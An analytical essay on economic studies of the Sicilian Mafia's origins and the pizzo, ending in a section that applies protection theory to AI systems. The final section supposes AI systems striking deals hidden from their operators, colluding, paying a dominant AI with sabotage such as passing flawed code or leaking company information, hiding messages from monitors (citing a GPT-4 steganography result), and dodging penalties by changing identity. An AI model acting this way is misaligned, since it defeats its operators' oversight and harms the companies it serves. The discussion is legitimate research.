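However, only about one municipality in six had any sulphur mines. Cutrera recorded some Mafia presence in about 205 municipalities, but fewer than 50 municipalities in the sulphur study had mines, so the Mafia must have had other reasons to be in at least 150 places. Buonanno and colleagues claim that sulphur is the only cause whose effect is both clearly identifiable and robust, though not that it was the only cause. They found no effect of citrus.

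That contradicts Dimico and colleagues, who found that citrus was the only industry that reliably mattered. They object that Cutrera's map shows the Mafia almost twenty years after the inquiry, by which time it had spread to new towns. Buonanno and colleagues prefer Cutrera because one outsider judged all the towns by one standard, whereas local officials might have been ignorant, frightened or complicit. Cutrera wrote that he relied on his personal judgement because crime statistics could not measure the Mafia. His map may be more consistent, but if he was wrong about where mafiosi were likely to be, the mistake would affect every town.

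### The drought of 1893 and the peasant leagues

Landowners wanted protection from more than thieves. In a report that Bandiera cites, a prefect of Palermo wrote that the upper classes used the Mafia against bandits and also to preserve influence they feared losing. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that this second use explains much of the Mafia's spread in the 1890s.

The threat came from the *Fasci dei Lavoratori*, workers' leagues that formed Italy's first mass socialist movement and were unrelated to the later Fascists. The first leagues appeared in the cities in 1891, and peasants began to form their own late in 1892. Many more people joined after a severe drought the following spring roughly halved the wheat harvest. By the end of 1893 there were 177 leagues in 161 municipalities. They demanded higher wages, longer leases, land redistribution and lower food taxes, which were twice as heavy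 in Sicily as in the rest of Italy.

Landowners asked the government to send the army. When it hesitated, they turned to rural guards with Mafia connections. At Caltavuturo in January 1893, peasants demonstrated for the return of common land that some local officials had taken. Mafiosi fired first, soldiers then shot into the crowd, and 11 peasants died. In January 1894 the government banned the leagues and arrested their leaders.

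Acemoglu and colleagues used rainfall, which neither the leagues nor the Mafia controlled, to test whether peasant leagues led to more Mafia activity. Simply comparing towns with and without leagues would be misleading, because a strong Mafia could prevent a league from forming. Using a sample of 245 municipalities, they estimated how much more likely low rainfall in the spring of 1893 made a peasant league, and then whether the towns where drought had encouraged leagues had more Mafia activity on Cutrera's map of 1900.

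A town that suffered badly from the drought was about 35 percentage points more likely to have a peasant league than one that suffered little. A league raised the town's score on the scale from 0 to 3 by about 1.5. These figures imply that a severe drought raised the score by about half a point. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the fight against the leagues may account for as much as 38 per cent of the Mafia's strength across Sicily in 1900. These estimates control for the Mafia's strength in 1885 and for sulphur, citrus and vineyards, so they concern its later spread more than its origins.

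The link between rainfall and the leagues is statistically fairly weak. The first-stage F-statistic is 6.15 with all the controls included, and economists usually want at least 10 before they trust a method of this kind. The relationship between leagues and the Mafia is also much weaker when estimated without using rainfall. The paper attributes this to mafiosi who kept leagues from forming, and it does find fewer leagues where the Mafia had been stronger in 1885.

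A bigger difficulty is that a failed harvest could have helped the Mafia without any leagues. Hungry people may steal, and in Bandiera's account owners hire protectors because of theft. Acemoglu and colleagues answer that rainfall in earlier and later years had no similar effect on the Mafia. This supports their argument, but they also describe the 1893 drought as almost unprecedented in severity, so milder years may not show what hunger alone would have done.

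They then used the same rainfall figures to estimate the Mafia's effect on the towns where it took hold. In the early twentieth century, these towns had markedly lower literacy and fewer public services. Votes in parliamentary elections were concentrated on fewer candidates, which fits reports of armed men stopping voters outside polling stations. Town councils that faced little competition had less reason to spend money on schools or water. By the 1970s the differences in secondary schooling and public services were smaller and less certain, but the effect on elections remained strong.

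Earlier economic and social indicators were unrelated to the drought, so it does not seem to have struck towns that were already worse off. But the rainfall figures cannot separate the Mafia's effect from that of the defeated leagues. If the failed harvest and the repression drove away the families who most wanted schools, literacy would have been lower even where the Mafia stayed weak.

### What the studies support together

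All four studies explain the Mafia by demand for force where the state was weak, but comparing Sicilian towns is a poor test of the state's role. Police were scarce and courts distrusted almost everywhere on the island, so a weak state cannot explain why one town had a strong Mafia and the next had none. A better test would compare Sicilian towns with places that had similar land, mines or crops but effective courts.

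The studies are also less independent than they look, because they rely on only two surveys of the Mafia, the inquiry of the 1880s and Cutrera's map. The average score was about 0.7 in the inquiry and 1.4 on the map. Acemoglu and colleagues think the Mafia expanded greatly between the two, which would explain the increase. But if local officials in the 1880s under-reported the Mafia, as Buonanno and colleagues suspect, the real increase was smaller. Both surveys came decades after the first reports of mafiosi, so none of these studies has data from when the Mafia began.

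There is fairly good evidence that the Mafia did well where people had valuable property that was easy to steal or damage. The sulphur study supports this best, because geology determined where the ore was. The citrus study also supports it, although the two studies disagree about which product mattered. There is also good evidence that the Mafia sold force to landlords against their peasants, since the records of the killings don't depend on the rainfall estimates. Bandiera's claim about divided land is less secure, because Pazzona's result is the opposite and Bandiera's test would look the same if small owners were just easier to intimidate than large ones.

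None of the four papers tests whether the Mafia guaranteed deals, a separate service from keeping thieves out of a grove or breaking up a peasant league.

Lemons and sulphur were exported, so growers and mine operators had to deal with merchants as well as thieves, and some may have wanted a guarantor to make sure the merchants paid. The link between these products and the Mafia is consistent with that, but it fits protection from theft equally well. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare towns whose goods were equally easy to steal but which differed in how often people sold on credit, traded with strangers or bought things whose quality they could not judge. Until someone does, the main evidence that Sicilian mafiosi guaranteed deals is individual accounts like that of the cattle-breeder who paid Peppe.

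## Whether the protection is real or extortion

The cattle-breeder paid Peppe so that a butcher would deal honestly with him. A Palermo shopkeeper who pays the *pizzo*, the regular payment that Sicilian businesses make to the Mafia, may be paying only so that the collector does not burn down his shop. Gambetta treats both men as customers for protection. Some of his critics answer that most payers are in the shopkeeper's position. Others think it is wrong to model the Mafia as a firm selling a service.

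### Relief from the seller's own threats

In *What Is the Business of Organized Crime?*, the economist Schelling (1976) defined organised crime as a monopoly maintained through extortion, disagreeing with the common view of it as a business enterprise. By Schelling's definition, an illegal bookmaker who pays a gang is its victim. He cannot ask the police for help, so the gang can take part of his earnings every year unless another gang takes them first. The gang has to drive its rivals away to protect its own income, which also gives the bookmaker some safety from them.

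The sociologist Raimondo Catanzaro made a similar argument about Sicily in 1988. *Shaping mafia power through extortion* (Scaglione and Punzo, 2025) reports that he described the Mafia as a "political entrepreneur" that uses its monopoly of violence in a territory to create the insecurity it then offers to relieve. The anthropologist Caroline Humphrey, who studied protection rackets in Russia in the 1990s, accepted that new markets without working commercial law created a demand for protectors. But she thought the rackets were mainly a way of living off other people's income by constant threat, and that they could grow far beyond any demand for their services. Schneider, who reports her view, thinks Gambetta leans towards the benign interpretation because he treats most mafia protection as more or less genuine.

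Gambetta acknowledged in his 1993 book that clients don't always choose to buy. Whether or not a person wants the Mafia's protection, he wrote, "one obtains it and is required to pay for it". Protection can be real even if the buyer never asked for it. The sociologist Federico Varese, who applied Gambetta's theory to Russia, distinguishes three kinds of criminal group. Predatory groups demand so much that the business collapses, extortive groups demand payment and give nothing in return, and protective groups supply a service that businesses may seek. The dispute is therefore a question of fact about each group, or even each payer, since the same family could protect a builder and extort money from a barber.

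Franchetti doubted that real protection can always be distinguished from extortion. In a passage Gambetta quotes, Franchetti called the distinction between harm avoided and benefit gained partly artificial, because the same act that saves a person from criminals' hostility can also bring him their friendship and its advantages. Gambetta adds that prosecutors in the Palermo trial of the 1980s expressed the same idea.

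The distinction is easier to define than to feel. Let *V* be what the mafioso saves the payer, compared with a world in which that mafioso did not exist. Let *T* be the damage he would do to the payer for refusing, and *P* the payment. The payer will pay if

*P* ≤ *V* + *T*,

but he is better off than he would be without the mafioso only if *P* is less than *V*.

Suppose thieves would take 100 a month from a shop, and a mafioso prevents 60 of that. He demands 200 a month, and the owner expects a further 500 a month in damage if he refuses. The owner pays, because any fee below 560 leaves him better off than refusing. He gets a real service worth 60 a month, but he is 140 a month worse off than if the mafioso had never existed. Both Gambetta, who sees the mafia as selling real protection, and his critics, who see extortion, could cite this case.

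The payment of 200 shows only that *V* and *T* together come to at least 200, so separating them takes other evidence. If the mafioso collects the payer's debts, settles his disputes or keeps his rivals away, *V* is above zero. If people who refuse to pay suffer fires that their neighbours do not, *T* is large. It also matters who would have committed the thefts, because a mafioso who takes a share of the stolen goods, as some did with stolen cattle, is charging for protection against a threat he helps create. People who stop paying and go unpunished are the most informative cases, because they lose only *V*.

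### A brotherhood that seeks power

Paoli's doctoral thesis, *The pledge to secrecy* (1997), describes Cosa Nostra and the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta as secret brotherhoods of about a hundred families each, whose initiation ceremony creates an artificial kinship among members. They serve many purposes, but Paoli thinks they mainly seek political rule over the local community rather than maximum profit. On this view, the pizzo is closer to tribute than to a price. Scaglione and Punzo report from Paoli's later work that the sum a family demands often matters less to it than the payer's submission, and that collecting the pizzo teaches new members how the Mafia operates.

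Other critics emphasise the Mafia's ties to the state. Umberto Santino, a Sicilian scholar of the Mafia, regards this *intreccio*, or interweaving, as the key to the Mafia's economy and power. Scalia says Santino combines economic, social, political and cultural causes, giving most weight to the economy and politics. Scalia thinks Gambetta and Paoli both pay too little attention to how Sicilian society was changing around the Mafia.

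The historian Salvatore Lupo reconstructed an early case of this interweaving from police and other archives. Emanuele Notarbartolo, a former mayor of Palermo and director of the Bank of Sicily, was murdered in 1893 after exposing a ring of fraudulent traders. The man accused of the murder sat in the national parliament and on the bank's council, and protected the mafiosi of his district. A court convicted him, but well-placed friends intervened and Italy's highest court overturned the conviction. Here a politician protected mafiosi, the reverse of the transaction in Gambetta's theory.

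According to a review of Marco Santoro's *Mafia Politics* (2022), Santoro also objects to the word "private". He argues that mafiosi aim to protect everyone in their area, that the protection is deeply personal, and that they acquire wealth to support the members of their group.

These accounts differ from Gambetta's partly because he asks what mafiosi sell, while Paoli and Santoro ask what kind of group mafiosi belong to. A brotherhood could run a protection business, and the initiation rites that Paoli describes could help its members trust one another. The theories do conflict over payments too small to be worth collecting, since a family would demand them if it wanted submission but not if it only wanted money.

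The evidence on this point is mixed. Police recorded a boss, Filippo Annatelli, complaining that if families stopped demanding payment "there's no more respect", and that newcomers set up shop in front of them and laughed. But Salvatore Lauricella, a boss of the Villabate clan just outside Palermo, wanted to drop the small payers. He thought 1,700 euros from one business would support his family and asked "what's the point of getting 500?" Annatelli's complaint also fits the economic theory, because a protector will soon have trouble frightening cheats if shopkeepers laugh at him.

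### From a few large payers to everyone

Scaglione and Punzo traced how the pizzo has changed since the 1970s. They reviewed earlier research, studied the files of six police operations in Palermo from 2018 to 2025, and interviewed ten experts between June 2022 and March 2024: three scholars, three magistrates, two journalists and two other observers. Business owners were not one of these groups, so we learn about payers mostly from investigators and from mafiosi who did not know the police were listening.

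In the 1970s and 1980s, mafiosi concentrated on a few large payers, especially builders. They took a fixed 3 per cent on public works and also helped choose who won the contracts. One magistrate told Scaglione and Punzo that extortion was a secondary activity at the time because drugs brought in far more. Extortion was still useful to the Mafia, since some businessmen who began by paying the pizzo later became partners of companies connected to it.

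This changed in the early 1990s. After the final verdict in the mass trial and the murders of the judges Giovanni Falcone and Paolo Borsellino in 1992, police arrested thousands of mafiosi, and hundreds of them began to cooperate with the state. The drug market was also moving from heroin to cocaine, where the 'Ndrangheta took the lead. Under Bernardo Provenzano, Cosa Nostra became less visible and began to collect from almost every business in its territory, on the principle "pay little but everyone pays". The small payments added up to a steady income and attracted less police attention. Shopkeepers also had less reason to risk reporting a sum they could afford. Collecting from everyone also reminded the whole district who controlled it.

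This is good evidence that the general pizzo was largely extortion. The Mafia extended its demands to small shops when it lost drug income and had to support more prisoners. Scaglione and Punzo describe no sudden increase in theft or cheating that would have made thousands of shopkeepers need a protector in the same few years. Some shopkeepers may have received help when they asked for it, but the Mafia's need for money explains the timing better than their need for protection does.

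### How much businesses paid

In *The economics of extortion* (2023), Balletta and Lavezzi matched the sums individual firms paid in extortion with the firms' accounts. As far as they knew, nobody had done this before. The payments come from a database that the Fondazione Chinnici in Palermo compiled, mainly from court documents. It covers about 2,300 cases of extortion in Sicily between 1987 and 2007, but most of the records do not give an exact sum. Balletta and Lavezzi found 488 exact monthly payments and obtained accounts for 120 limited companies that had made them.

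The average payment was 577 euros a month, excluding one builder who paid about 14,000. Wholesalers paid 292 on average and land transport firms 880. The estimates imply that, within a trade, a firm with ten times the fixed assets of another paid only about a quarter more. In construction and transport it may have paid up to twice as much, perhaps because mafiosi knew those trades well enough to judge what a firm could afford.

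An almost flat payment is a much heavier burden on a small firm than on a large one. At 577 a month, a firm pays 6,924 a year, which is 40 per cent of a profit of about 17,300 but 2 per cent of a profit of about 346,000. Balletta and Lavezzi found in the accounts that the median payment took more than 40 per cent of operating profits among the smallest quarter of firms and about 2 per cent among the largest quarter.

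The 40 per cent figure is less certain than the contrast between small and large firms. Only 94 firms had both the necessary data and positive profits, so each quarter contains about two dozen. For many firms, the accounts come from years after the recorded payment. Small firms may also hide more of their profits from the tax authorities, which would make the pizzo look heavier than it was. Balletta and Lavezzi tried adjusting for this with a study of developing countries, where very small firms reported 72 per cent of their sales. They calculate that this lowers the burden on the smallest firms from 47 to 28 per cent, but 72 per cent of 47 is 34. Either way, the burden on small firms is still many times that on large ones.

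The cases also come from investigations, so they are not a random sample. Balletta and Lavezzi think few of them began with a victim's complaint, because the evidence usually came from mafiosi's account books, notes to one another and confessions. When they gave more weight to provinces and trades with few recorded cases, the overall result did not change. But they left out one-off payments, which builders usually make when a site opens, so the figures are more informative about firms that pay every month.

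Their model explains why a profit-seeking Mafia might take a larger share from small firms. The Mafia can see how large a firm is, but not how profitable. Suppose a good restaurant earns 100 if it is large and 50 if it stays small, and a mediocre one can only be small and earns 30. If the Mafia could tell them apart, it would take 100 from the first and 30 from the second. But it can only set its demands by size, and if it demands 100 from large restaurants and 30 from small ones, the good restaurant will stay small and keep 20. To prevent this, the Mafia can demand no more than 80 from a large restaurant. It then takes everything the mediocre restaurant earns, but only four fifths of what the good one earns.

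With one restaurant of each kind, the Mafia collects 110. If there are three good restaurants for every mediocre one, it collects 270 from every four restaurants. It could collect 300 by demanding at least 50 from small restaurants. The good ones would then gain nothing by staying small, so it could take 100 from each, although the mediocre one would close. Extortion can therefore keep some firms small and others out of the market. In 2001, about 81 per cent of Sicilian businesses had only one or two employees, compared with 78 per cent in southern regions where organised crime is not pervasive. This fits the model, but a three-point gap could easily have other causes.

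The firms in this model receive nothing for their money, so the model assumes extortion instead of testing for it. The pattern of payments doesn't show whether protection is real either. Balletta and Lavezzi cite a study of a Depression-era cartel of Chicago pasta makers, where the racketeers who enforced the agreement also took proportionally more from small firms. Varese found that Russian kiosk owners paid nearly the same sum whatever their turnover, which he attributed to the high cost of checking each kiosk's sales. A provider of genuine protection might charge a flat fee for the same reason.

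Piemontese (2020), in *Uncovering Illegal and Underground Economies*, estimates that mafias in northern Italy take between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the output of the firms that pay them. This range is not directly comparable with the 40 per cent figure, which is a share of profit. If a firm keeps a tenth of its output as profit, 5 per cent of output is half of its profit. Piemontese also had to infer the payments, so we cannot tell from her figures whether the burden is lighter in the north.

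Regular collection from every business in a territory resembles taxation, so scholars have compared states with rackets. In a 1985 essay, the sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers often charged their subjects for protection against wars that the rulers themselves had provoked. Mancur Olson compared early rulers to bandits who settle in one place. Because they expect to collect again, such bandits leave people enough to keep producing and drive other bandits away. These arguments concern how states began, and they do not make a modern tax office a racket. A Sicilian business owner can read the tax law, challenge a bill in court and vote against the government that set the rate, but has no independent judge to turn to in a dispute with a boss over the pizzo. Tax revenue also funds schools and roads that people can use however little they paid. The pizzo also falls more heavily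 on the smallest firms. In Balletta and Lavezzi's sample, state taxes took around 40 per cent of operating profits from small and large firms alike, while the smallest firms lost roughly 70 per cent to the state and the Mafia together.

### Refusing to pay

In January 1991 a Palermo businessman named Libero Grassi published an open letter in the *Giornale di Sicilia* denouncing extortion and refusing to pay. Other business owners left him isolated, and on 29 August Cosa Nostra murdered him. According to *Curtailing Corruption* (2017), public anger over his death and the 1992 murders of Falcone and Borsellino led to protests. In the formula, Grassi's murder made *T* very large for every other business in the city, since each owner now knew he might be killed for refusing.

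In 2004, stickers appeared in Palermo declaring that a people who pay the pizzo are a people without dignity. The movement that made them, Addiopizzo ("goodbye pizzo"), publishes a list of businesses that refuse to pay. According to Battisti, Lavezzi and colleagues, the list is meant to encourage civic-minded consumers to buy from these businesses, so that owners have a financial reason to join. Hundreds of businesses eventually joined.

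A long list also protects its members. Grassi was alone, so his murder removed the only public example of refusal. If three hundred shops refuse, burning one still leaves 299 that refuse, and the attack is likely to bring an immediate investigation. A former extortionist who was cooperating with the state said that mafiosi left Addiopizzo's members alone because they caused more trouble than the money was worth, and an investigator told Scaglione and Punzo the same thing. Police also recorded bosses complaining about businessmen who informed on them and discussing whether to give up the pizzo altogether.

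These businesses come close to the most informative case, people who stop paying and go unpunished. Scaglione and Punzo write that court cases over the past two decades include hundreds of business owners who reported extortion and then went on trading normally. If the pizzo had bought them essential protection, many should have run into trouble with thieves, cheating suppliers or unpaid bills. They did not, which suggests that *V* was small for them and that they had paid mainly out of fear.

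However, owners chose whether to refuse. Battisti and colleagues treat joining Addiopizzo as a decision in which owners weigh benefits against drawbacks, and an owner who relied on a mafioso to collect his debts or keep a rival away had more to lose by joining. People who reported extortion may also have received more police attention than ordinary shopkeepers. Their experience is therefore good evidence about people who refused, but much weaker evidence about those who continued to pay.

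### Paying for convenience

The people who continued to pay may increasingly be willing customers. Maurizio de Lucia, a Palermo prosecutor, said in 2023 that people paid "not just out of fear but out of convenience", and that some even offered themselves to the Mafia. Addiopizzo similarly said in 2024 that many payers were complicit. According to Scaglione and Punzo, builders in particular ask mafiosi in return to eliminate their competitors, collect debts, recover stolen goods, resolve labour disputes and mediate quarrels between neighbours. These are the services in Gambetta's theory, and *V* is clearly above zero for a builder who requests and receives them.

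Prosecutors and Addiopizzo may have seen more willing clients than frightened payers. Police who record a builder's conversations will hear his requests to a boss, but they will record little evidence of a baker silently handing over an envelope. A payer who comes to court, however, will probably say that he was afraid, because a court may treat a willing client as an accomplice.

The share of willing payers could also have grown without anybody becoming more willing. Suppose 100 businesses in a district pay the Mafia, 30 because they want its services and 70 out of fear. If 40 of the frightened businesses join Addiopizzo and stop paying, 60 payers are left, and the willing share rises from 30 to 50 per cent. The case files that Scaglione and Punzo studied all date from 2018 or later, so they cannot show how common willing payment was earlier. The examples of Franchetti's millers and the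 builders who went to Angelo Siino suggest that it was already common.

Mafiosi have also changed the form of payment. Italy's anti-racket commissioner uses the term "Racket 2.0" for cases in which they make a business buy from a particular supplier, hire a particular person or pay for guards. Suppose a bar's supplies would normally cost 2,000 euros a month, and the imposed supplier charges 10 per cent more. The owner pays an extra 200 euros, but the invoice looks ordinary, and he may think of it as a bad deal rather than extortion. Since he would have needed supplies anyway, he has less reason to risk going to the police. He does receive the goods, but he could have bought them for less elsewhere, and he gets no protection unless the Mafia also does something for him.

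### Palermo in 2025

The files of the 2025 investigations describe families that still collect protection money but have trouble working together. The commission that once coordinated them stopped functioning after the arrest of Salvatore Riina, the Corleonesi leader, and in 2018 police stopped an attempt to rebuild it. Without it, nobody has the authority to decide which family may collect from which street. In one recording, a boss named Cusimano refused to accept the authority of another, Michele Micalizzi, and threatened to take up his revolver again over territory. In September 2020, two armed groups had already fired at each other in daylight in the Zen, a poor district in northern Palermo.

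These disputes weaken even the most basic service a shopkeeper gets for paying the pizzo, keeping other collectors away. If two groups claim the same street, paying one does not protect him from the other.

Scaglione and Punzo report that the pizzo remains pervasive in poorer areas such as the Zen, Brancaccio and Borgo Vecchio, but has weakened in better-off residential areas such as Libertà and Viale Lazio, where Addiopizzo has more support. The movement could explain this difference, but so could wealth, since richer residents can more easily choose where to shop and business owners in richer areas may have more confidence in the police.

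The families need the money partly to support their imprisoned members. It goes into a common fund, and the boss of the Santa Maria del Gesù family kept a ledger of the businesses that paid and of what the family spent on its prisoners. Another boss complained that the family was not a bank and that its members were not employees of the national social security institute. This supports the view that the Mafia is a brotherhood with obligations to its members. It also shows that how the families spend the money may have little to do with protecting the businesses that paid it.

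According to one of the experts, recruits are also less capable than they used to be. Giancarlo Romano, a boss from Brancaccio, compared his own generation with earlier mafiosi who knew doctors, lawyers and powerful people across Europe. "Do we have to live off hash blocks?" he asked. Nigerian criminal groups now operate in Ballarò, in the old centre, which would have been unthinkable when Cosa Nostra was at its strongest. Families have turned to illegal online betting, which one scholar described as one of their main sources of income. When the clan that supplied drugs to the Zen ran short, it let dealers find their own suppliers and charged them a levy that varied by drug.

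The Mafia's business contacts have lasted better. Investigators reported in 2025 that some families and business networks they had identified in the 1980s were still trying to control public contracts. Matteo Messina Denaro, a boss caught in 2023 after thirty years in hiding, had also seen contracts as a way to reach politicians.

### Which payments buy something

The best sign of a real service is that the payer asked for it. A builder who asks a mafioso to recover a debt, or a firm that asks him to keep rivals out of a tender, can tell whether he did it. The service is real to the buyer even though it harms someone else. Criminals also have good reason to buy protection. When a payer asked for nothing and received nothing he could identify, as seems to have been common under the general collection of the 1990s, the payment was probably extortion.

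Protection from theft is harder to classify because we need to know whether the mafiosi selling it controlled the thieves. We can rarely tell from the evidence on nineteenth-century Sicily, nor can we estimate how many owners hired mafiosi willingly and how many were in Dr Galati's position. In recent decades, the balance between willing and coerced customers has probably differed by trade. Small shopkeepers have premises that are easy to burn, usually gain less than builders from excluding rivals, and paid the largest share of their profits. Builders more often wanted something from the Mafia, although many also paid under threat.

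These judgements rest on particular cases, because no study has counted how many payers received a service. The Fondazione Chinnici's database records the sum paid and whether mafiosi also imposed suppliers or workers. Researchers could add whether each payer had asked for anything, what he received, and what happened to him if he stopped paying.

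## Whether a dominant AI system could sell enforcement to weaker ones

Suppose one company's AI system has spare computing time and another's has the results of a long scientific search. Both would gain from a swap, but like the farmer and the miller, neither wants to deliver first, and again no court will help. The two systems may have hidden the deal from the people who run them. Even an open deal might not be binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) describes the law on AI agents' contractual obligations as still underdeveloped. Now suppose a third system can damage either of them in ways they can't prevent or match. For a fee, it offers to punish whichever one cheats.

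Nobody seems to have published an analysis of this arrangement as a protection business. The closest comparison is the Delegation Risk Framework's *Criminal Organizations*, a web page about how criminals trust one another without courts. It draws lessons for people who design AI systems, such as demanding proof of good behaviour that is hard for a deceptive system to fake, but it does not discuss an AI system that sells enforcement. The economist Henry Thompson has written separately about the Mafia and AI. His *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson 2025) cites his own article on the Mafia among works on cooperation without a state, but does not compare the two subjects. The argument that follows therefore applies Gambetta's and Dixit's theory to a case neither of them considered, and there is no known market of this kind to test it on.

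### Arbitrators that check intentions and arbitrators that punish

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways AI systems could make believable promises to one another. One is to set up a central arbitrator, which could examine a system before a deal and tell the other party whether that system intends to keep its word. Or the arbitrator could punish a system after it breaks its word, like the guarantor at a horse sale.

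Leskelä focuses on the arbitrator that checks intentions. She thinks systems with unusual preferences about rules would accept it more readily than an arbitrator that punishes, because they need only expect to benefit on average from being able to make credible promises. She hopes the arbitrator could also include a minimal rule against aggression, so that nobody could use it to make extortion more effective.

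She sets the punishing arbitrator aside because others had already discussed it and because a world with a central power that can punish everyone is not "meaningfully multipolar", meaning it no longer contains several AI systems of comparable strength. That limit is sensible for her question of how comparable powers could commit themselves, but it does not make a punishing arbitrator less likely to appear.

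The two kinds of arbitrator may also be hard to separate. An arbitrator that reads other systems' intentions has to stay far more capable than any of them, and Leskelä expects this to require vastly more computing power. A system with that advantage could probably also harm the others. The main safeguard in her account is that the arbitrator would probably have no other goals, and its builders would have to ensure this remained true as the system grew.

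An arbitrator would also need a lot of resources. Leskelä points out that people cannot predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain, and still mostly don't understand the 302 neurons of a well-studied roundworm. Even a much more capable system might therefore have to judge others partly by their history and small inconsistencies in their behaviour. As its clients improved themselves, it would have to grow too, and they would have to supply the resources.

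Suppose the arbitrator costs 30 a period to run and enables deals worth 40 to its clients. They can afford it until they have made the best deals and the remaining ones are worth only 20. Leskelä thinks this might do little harm, because the systems may by then have settled into stable cooperation. But an arbitrator with its own goals would lose its income at that point, and so would have the same interest in its clients' distrust of one another that Gambetta attributes to the mafioso.

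Leskelä suggests three ways such an arbitrator might arise. People in AI laboratories or safety organisations could build one. AI systems could build one together, watching each other as they did so to prevent any of them from secretly biasing it. Or an agent with some other goal could take on the role because it brings security and resources. The third possibility resembles the Mafia, except that Leskelä imagines an agent that others already happen to find unusually credible, while many mafiosi first had to make people fear them.

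### Whether weaker systems would need a protector

The Sicilian theory begins with the absence of a trusted public authority. In Pavlov and Sardell's computer simulation, removing strong public enforcement led to more bandits, lower peasant production and work for mafiosi as protectors. They assumed that the Mafia's violent reputation let it control bandits with a fifth of the bandits' manpower, so the simulation illustrates the theory more than it tests it. AI systems that make secret deals would have no public enforcement for those deals from the start.

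Weaker AI systems might not need a protector. According to *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, two AI systems might be able to inspect each other's minds to check for honesty. If that proved too hard, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly oversee the construction of a third AI that both trust. A farmer dealing with a miller has none of these options. The page also describes it as plausible that one AI will overcome all its competitors, which would leave no weaker systems to buy protection.

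Leskelä is more doubtful about inspection. If developers keep building AI systems by training large networks, those systems may be as opaque to one another as human brains are. People at least share an evolutionary history that adapted them to live together, while systems from different developers might have less in common. A system could also make itself easy to read after secretly arranging something in the outside world that would let it cheat. Demand for a protector therefore depends on whether it is easier for an AI system to hide its intentions or for another to detect them, a technical question that nobody has settled.

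A protector also cannot enforce a deal until the parties have agreed on its terms. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains why highly capable systems might fail to agree. Suppose one deal gives system A a gain of 8 and system B a gain of 4, and another gives each system 5. If A insists on the largest total and B insists on equal shares, they get nothing. They could look for a rule to decide between the two principles, but each rule would favour one system, so they would face the same disagreement again.

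A dominant system could end the argument by imposing one of the deals. The Sicilian cattle-breeder said that he and the butcher needed Peppe to make them agree, so clients may be paying partly for this. The protector could also sell the choice of deal. B would pay up to 1 to get the equal deal, but A would pay up to 3 to avoid it, so a protector that sold to the higher bidder would impose the unequal one.

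### Catching a cheat

A guarantor has to find out who cheated, and an AI system strong enough to punish another may not be able to understand it. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) warns that human monitoring and enforcement might fail when AI agents make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. A dominant AI system could probably keep up with the speed, but it might find the decisions as hard to interpret as people do.

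A protector's clients could also hide things from it. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to pass a secret message to another inside innocent-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4, released in 2023, succeeded without detection 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the older GPT-3.5. Success rates rose significantly when the sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A protector would be more capable than its clients, so it might detect more than the overseer did. But systems that can hide messages from their human operators can try the same methods on a protector, to cheat a partner or to trade without paying the fee.

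The camorrista at the card table could detect cheating more easily because the game took place in front of him. A dominant system could similarly require its clients to trade on computers that it controls. It would then see whether the second delivery arrived, and it could take its fee on the spot. This works best for goods whose quality it can check immediately. If a client delivers scientific results that turn out to be false a year later, the protector has to decide whether the client lied or made an honest mistake, just as the guarantor of a horse had to do when the horse went lame.

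### Penalties that matter to an AI system

Beatings and fires do not in themselves deter a computer program, so the protector needs to threaten something that affects what the program is trying to achieve. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list penalties that a system's operators could use against AI agents that collude. Operators could lower an agent's reward or trust score, take away its tools, memory or communication channels, or exclude it from dealings with other agents, temporarily or permanently.

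A dominant AI system could use some of these penalties but probably not all of them. Lowering the reward an agent learns from requires control of its training, which normally only its developer has. The protector could more easily cut off an agent's computing power, damage its data or tell others to stop dealing with it. Hammond and colleagues give a similar example of AI extortion, in which one system hacks another to limit its resources or its ability to operate.

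However, an AI system may be able to escape a penalty in a way a horse dealer could not. Idowu and colleagues note that developers can copy, modify or restart agents at almost no cost. If a platform bans one version, the developer can change a small part of it and release it under a new name. A penalty that affects only the old identity can therefore be no worse for the agent than having to take on a new one.

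Let *F* be the penalty and *c* the cost of a new identity. If cheating brings in 50 and the protector detects it with probability *q*, the condition for deterrence changes from *q* × *F* ≥ 50 to

*q* × min(*F*, *c*) ≥ 50,

where min(*F*, *c*) is the smaller of the two. With *q* at one half, a penalty of 100 is enough for an agent that cannot change its identity. If a new identity costs 20, the expected loss is only 10, and raising the penalty to 1,000 makes no difference.

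Copying is less useful against penalties that destroy assets. If the new version needs the same computers as the old one and pursues the same goal, losing those computers hurts it just as much. A system with backups may lose little when one copy is deleted, but it would be hurt by losing the hardware that runs all its copies. The protector could also ask each client for a valuable deposit and keep it if the client cheated. The client could not get the deposit back by changing its identity, but deposits would also give the protector more to steal.

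### What clients could pay with

The weaker systems need something to give in exchange for enforcement. They could offer computing time, but it usually belongs to the companies that run them, which may notice if it goes missing. A secret deal is therefore more likely to last if clients provide services that leave few traces. A system that reviews code could let a flaw pass, and one that works inside a company could report what it sees there. Gambetta found that mafiosi accepted favours and credit as well as money. A dominant system might find favours more useful than computing time, because they would give it influence in places it could not otherwise reach.

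A far more capable system might still want work from weaker ones. Thompson makes this argument about humans and a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Suppose the dominant system can do a task in one hour that takes a weaker system ten, but an hour of its time is worth 100 in other work and an hour of the weaker system's time is worth 1. The dominant system would give up 100 in other work by doing the task, while the weaker system would give up only 10. Both gain if the dominant system pays the weaker one any amount between 10 and 100 to do it.

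### Reputation and believable threats

A dominant AI system could rely on its reputation to sell enforcement, as mafiosi did. Its clients could check its digital signature, which would expose impostors more reliably than any check available to a Sicilian shopkeeper. They would have more difficulty judging whether it would stay honest.

Leskelä argues that clients learn little from a protector's good record if the stakes keep growing. Most systems would behave honestly while little was at stake, whatever they planned to do later. For example, a protector with fees of 10 a period and a discount factor of 0.9 refuses bribes up to 90 if it would lose all its future fees by betraying a client. After it turns down bribes of 20, 40 and 80, clients know only that its limit is at least 80. It then accepts a bribe of 160.

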